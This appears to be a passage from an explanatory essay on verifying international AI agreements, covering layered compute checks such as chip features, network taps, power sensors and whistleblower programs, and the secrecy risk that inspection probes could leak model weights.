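Outside checks work much better together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chip, two use separate devices (taps on the network between chips, and sensors for signals such as power), and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs and staff interviews. To go undetected, a false count would have to match the network records, the power readings and what employees know.

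The technical layers also provide information that other layers need. Network records can show a computation's inputs, so an inspector can re-run part of it and learn how much energy the declared work should have used. The layers are therefore not fully independent, and a developer who corrupted the network records would weaken the energy check too.

Re-running also requires the developer's code and data, which no company or government wants to give a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests using a data center that both sides have inspected and that can check computations without revealing them, and installing special verification hardware in the data centers under inspection. This is a much bigger project than adding a counter, but the paper predicts it will be possible within a few years of serious effort.

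Sensors also raise a secrecy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical emissions to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, so a spy could use a regulator's probe to do the same. Sampling more slowly may help. Their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 percent when they cut the rate from 10 million readings a second to 38,000, though they didn't test how much the slower readings still leak. The probes also require physical access to the GPUs and probably inspectors on site all the time. A developer with secrets to protect might prefer to let a regulator audit the design of a counter that releases eight bytes a month.
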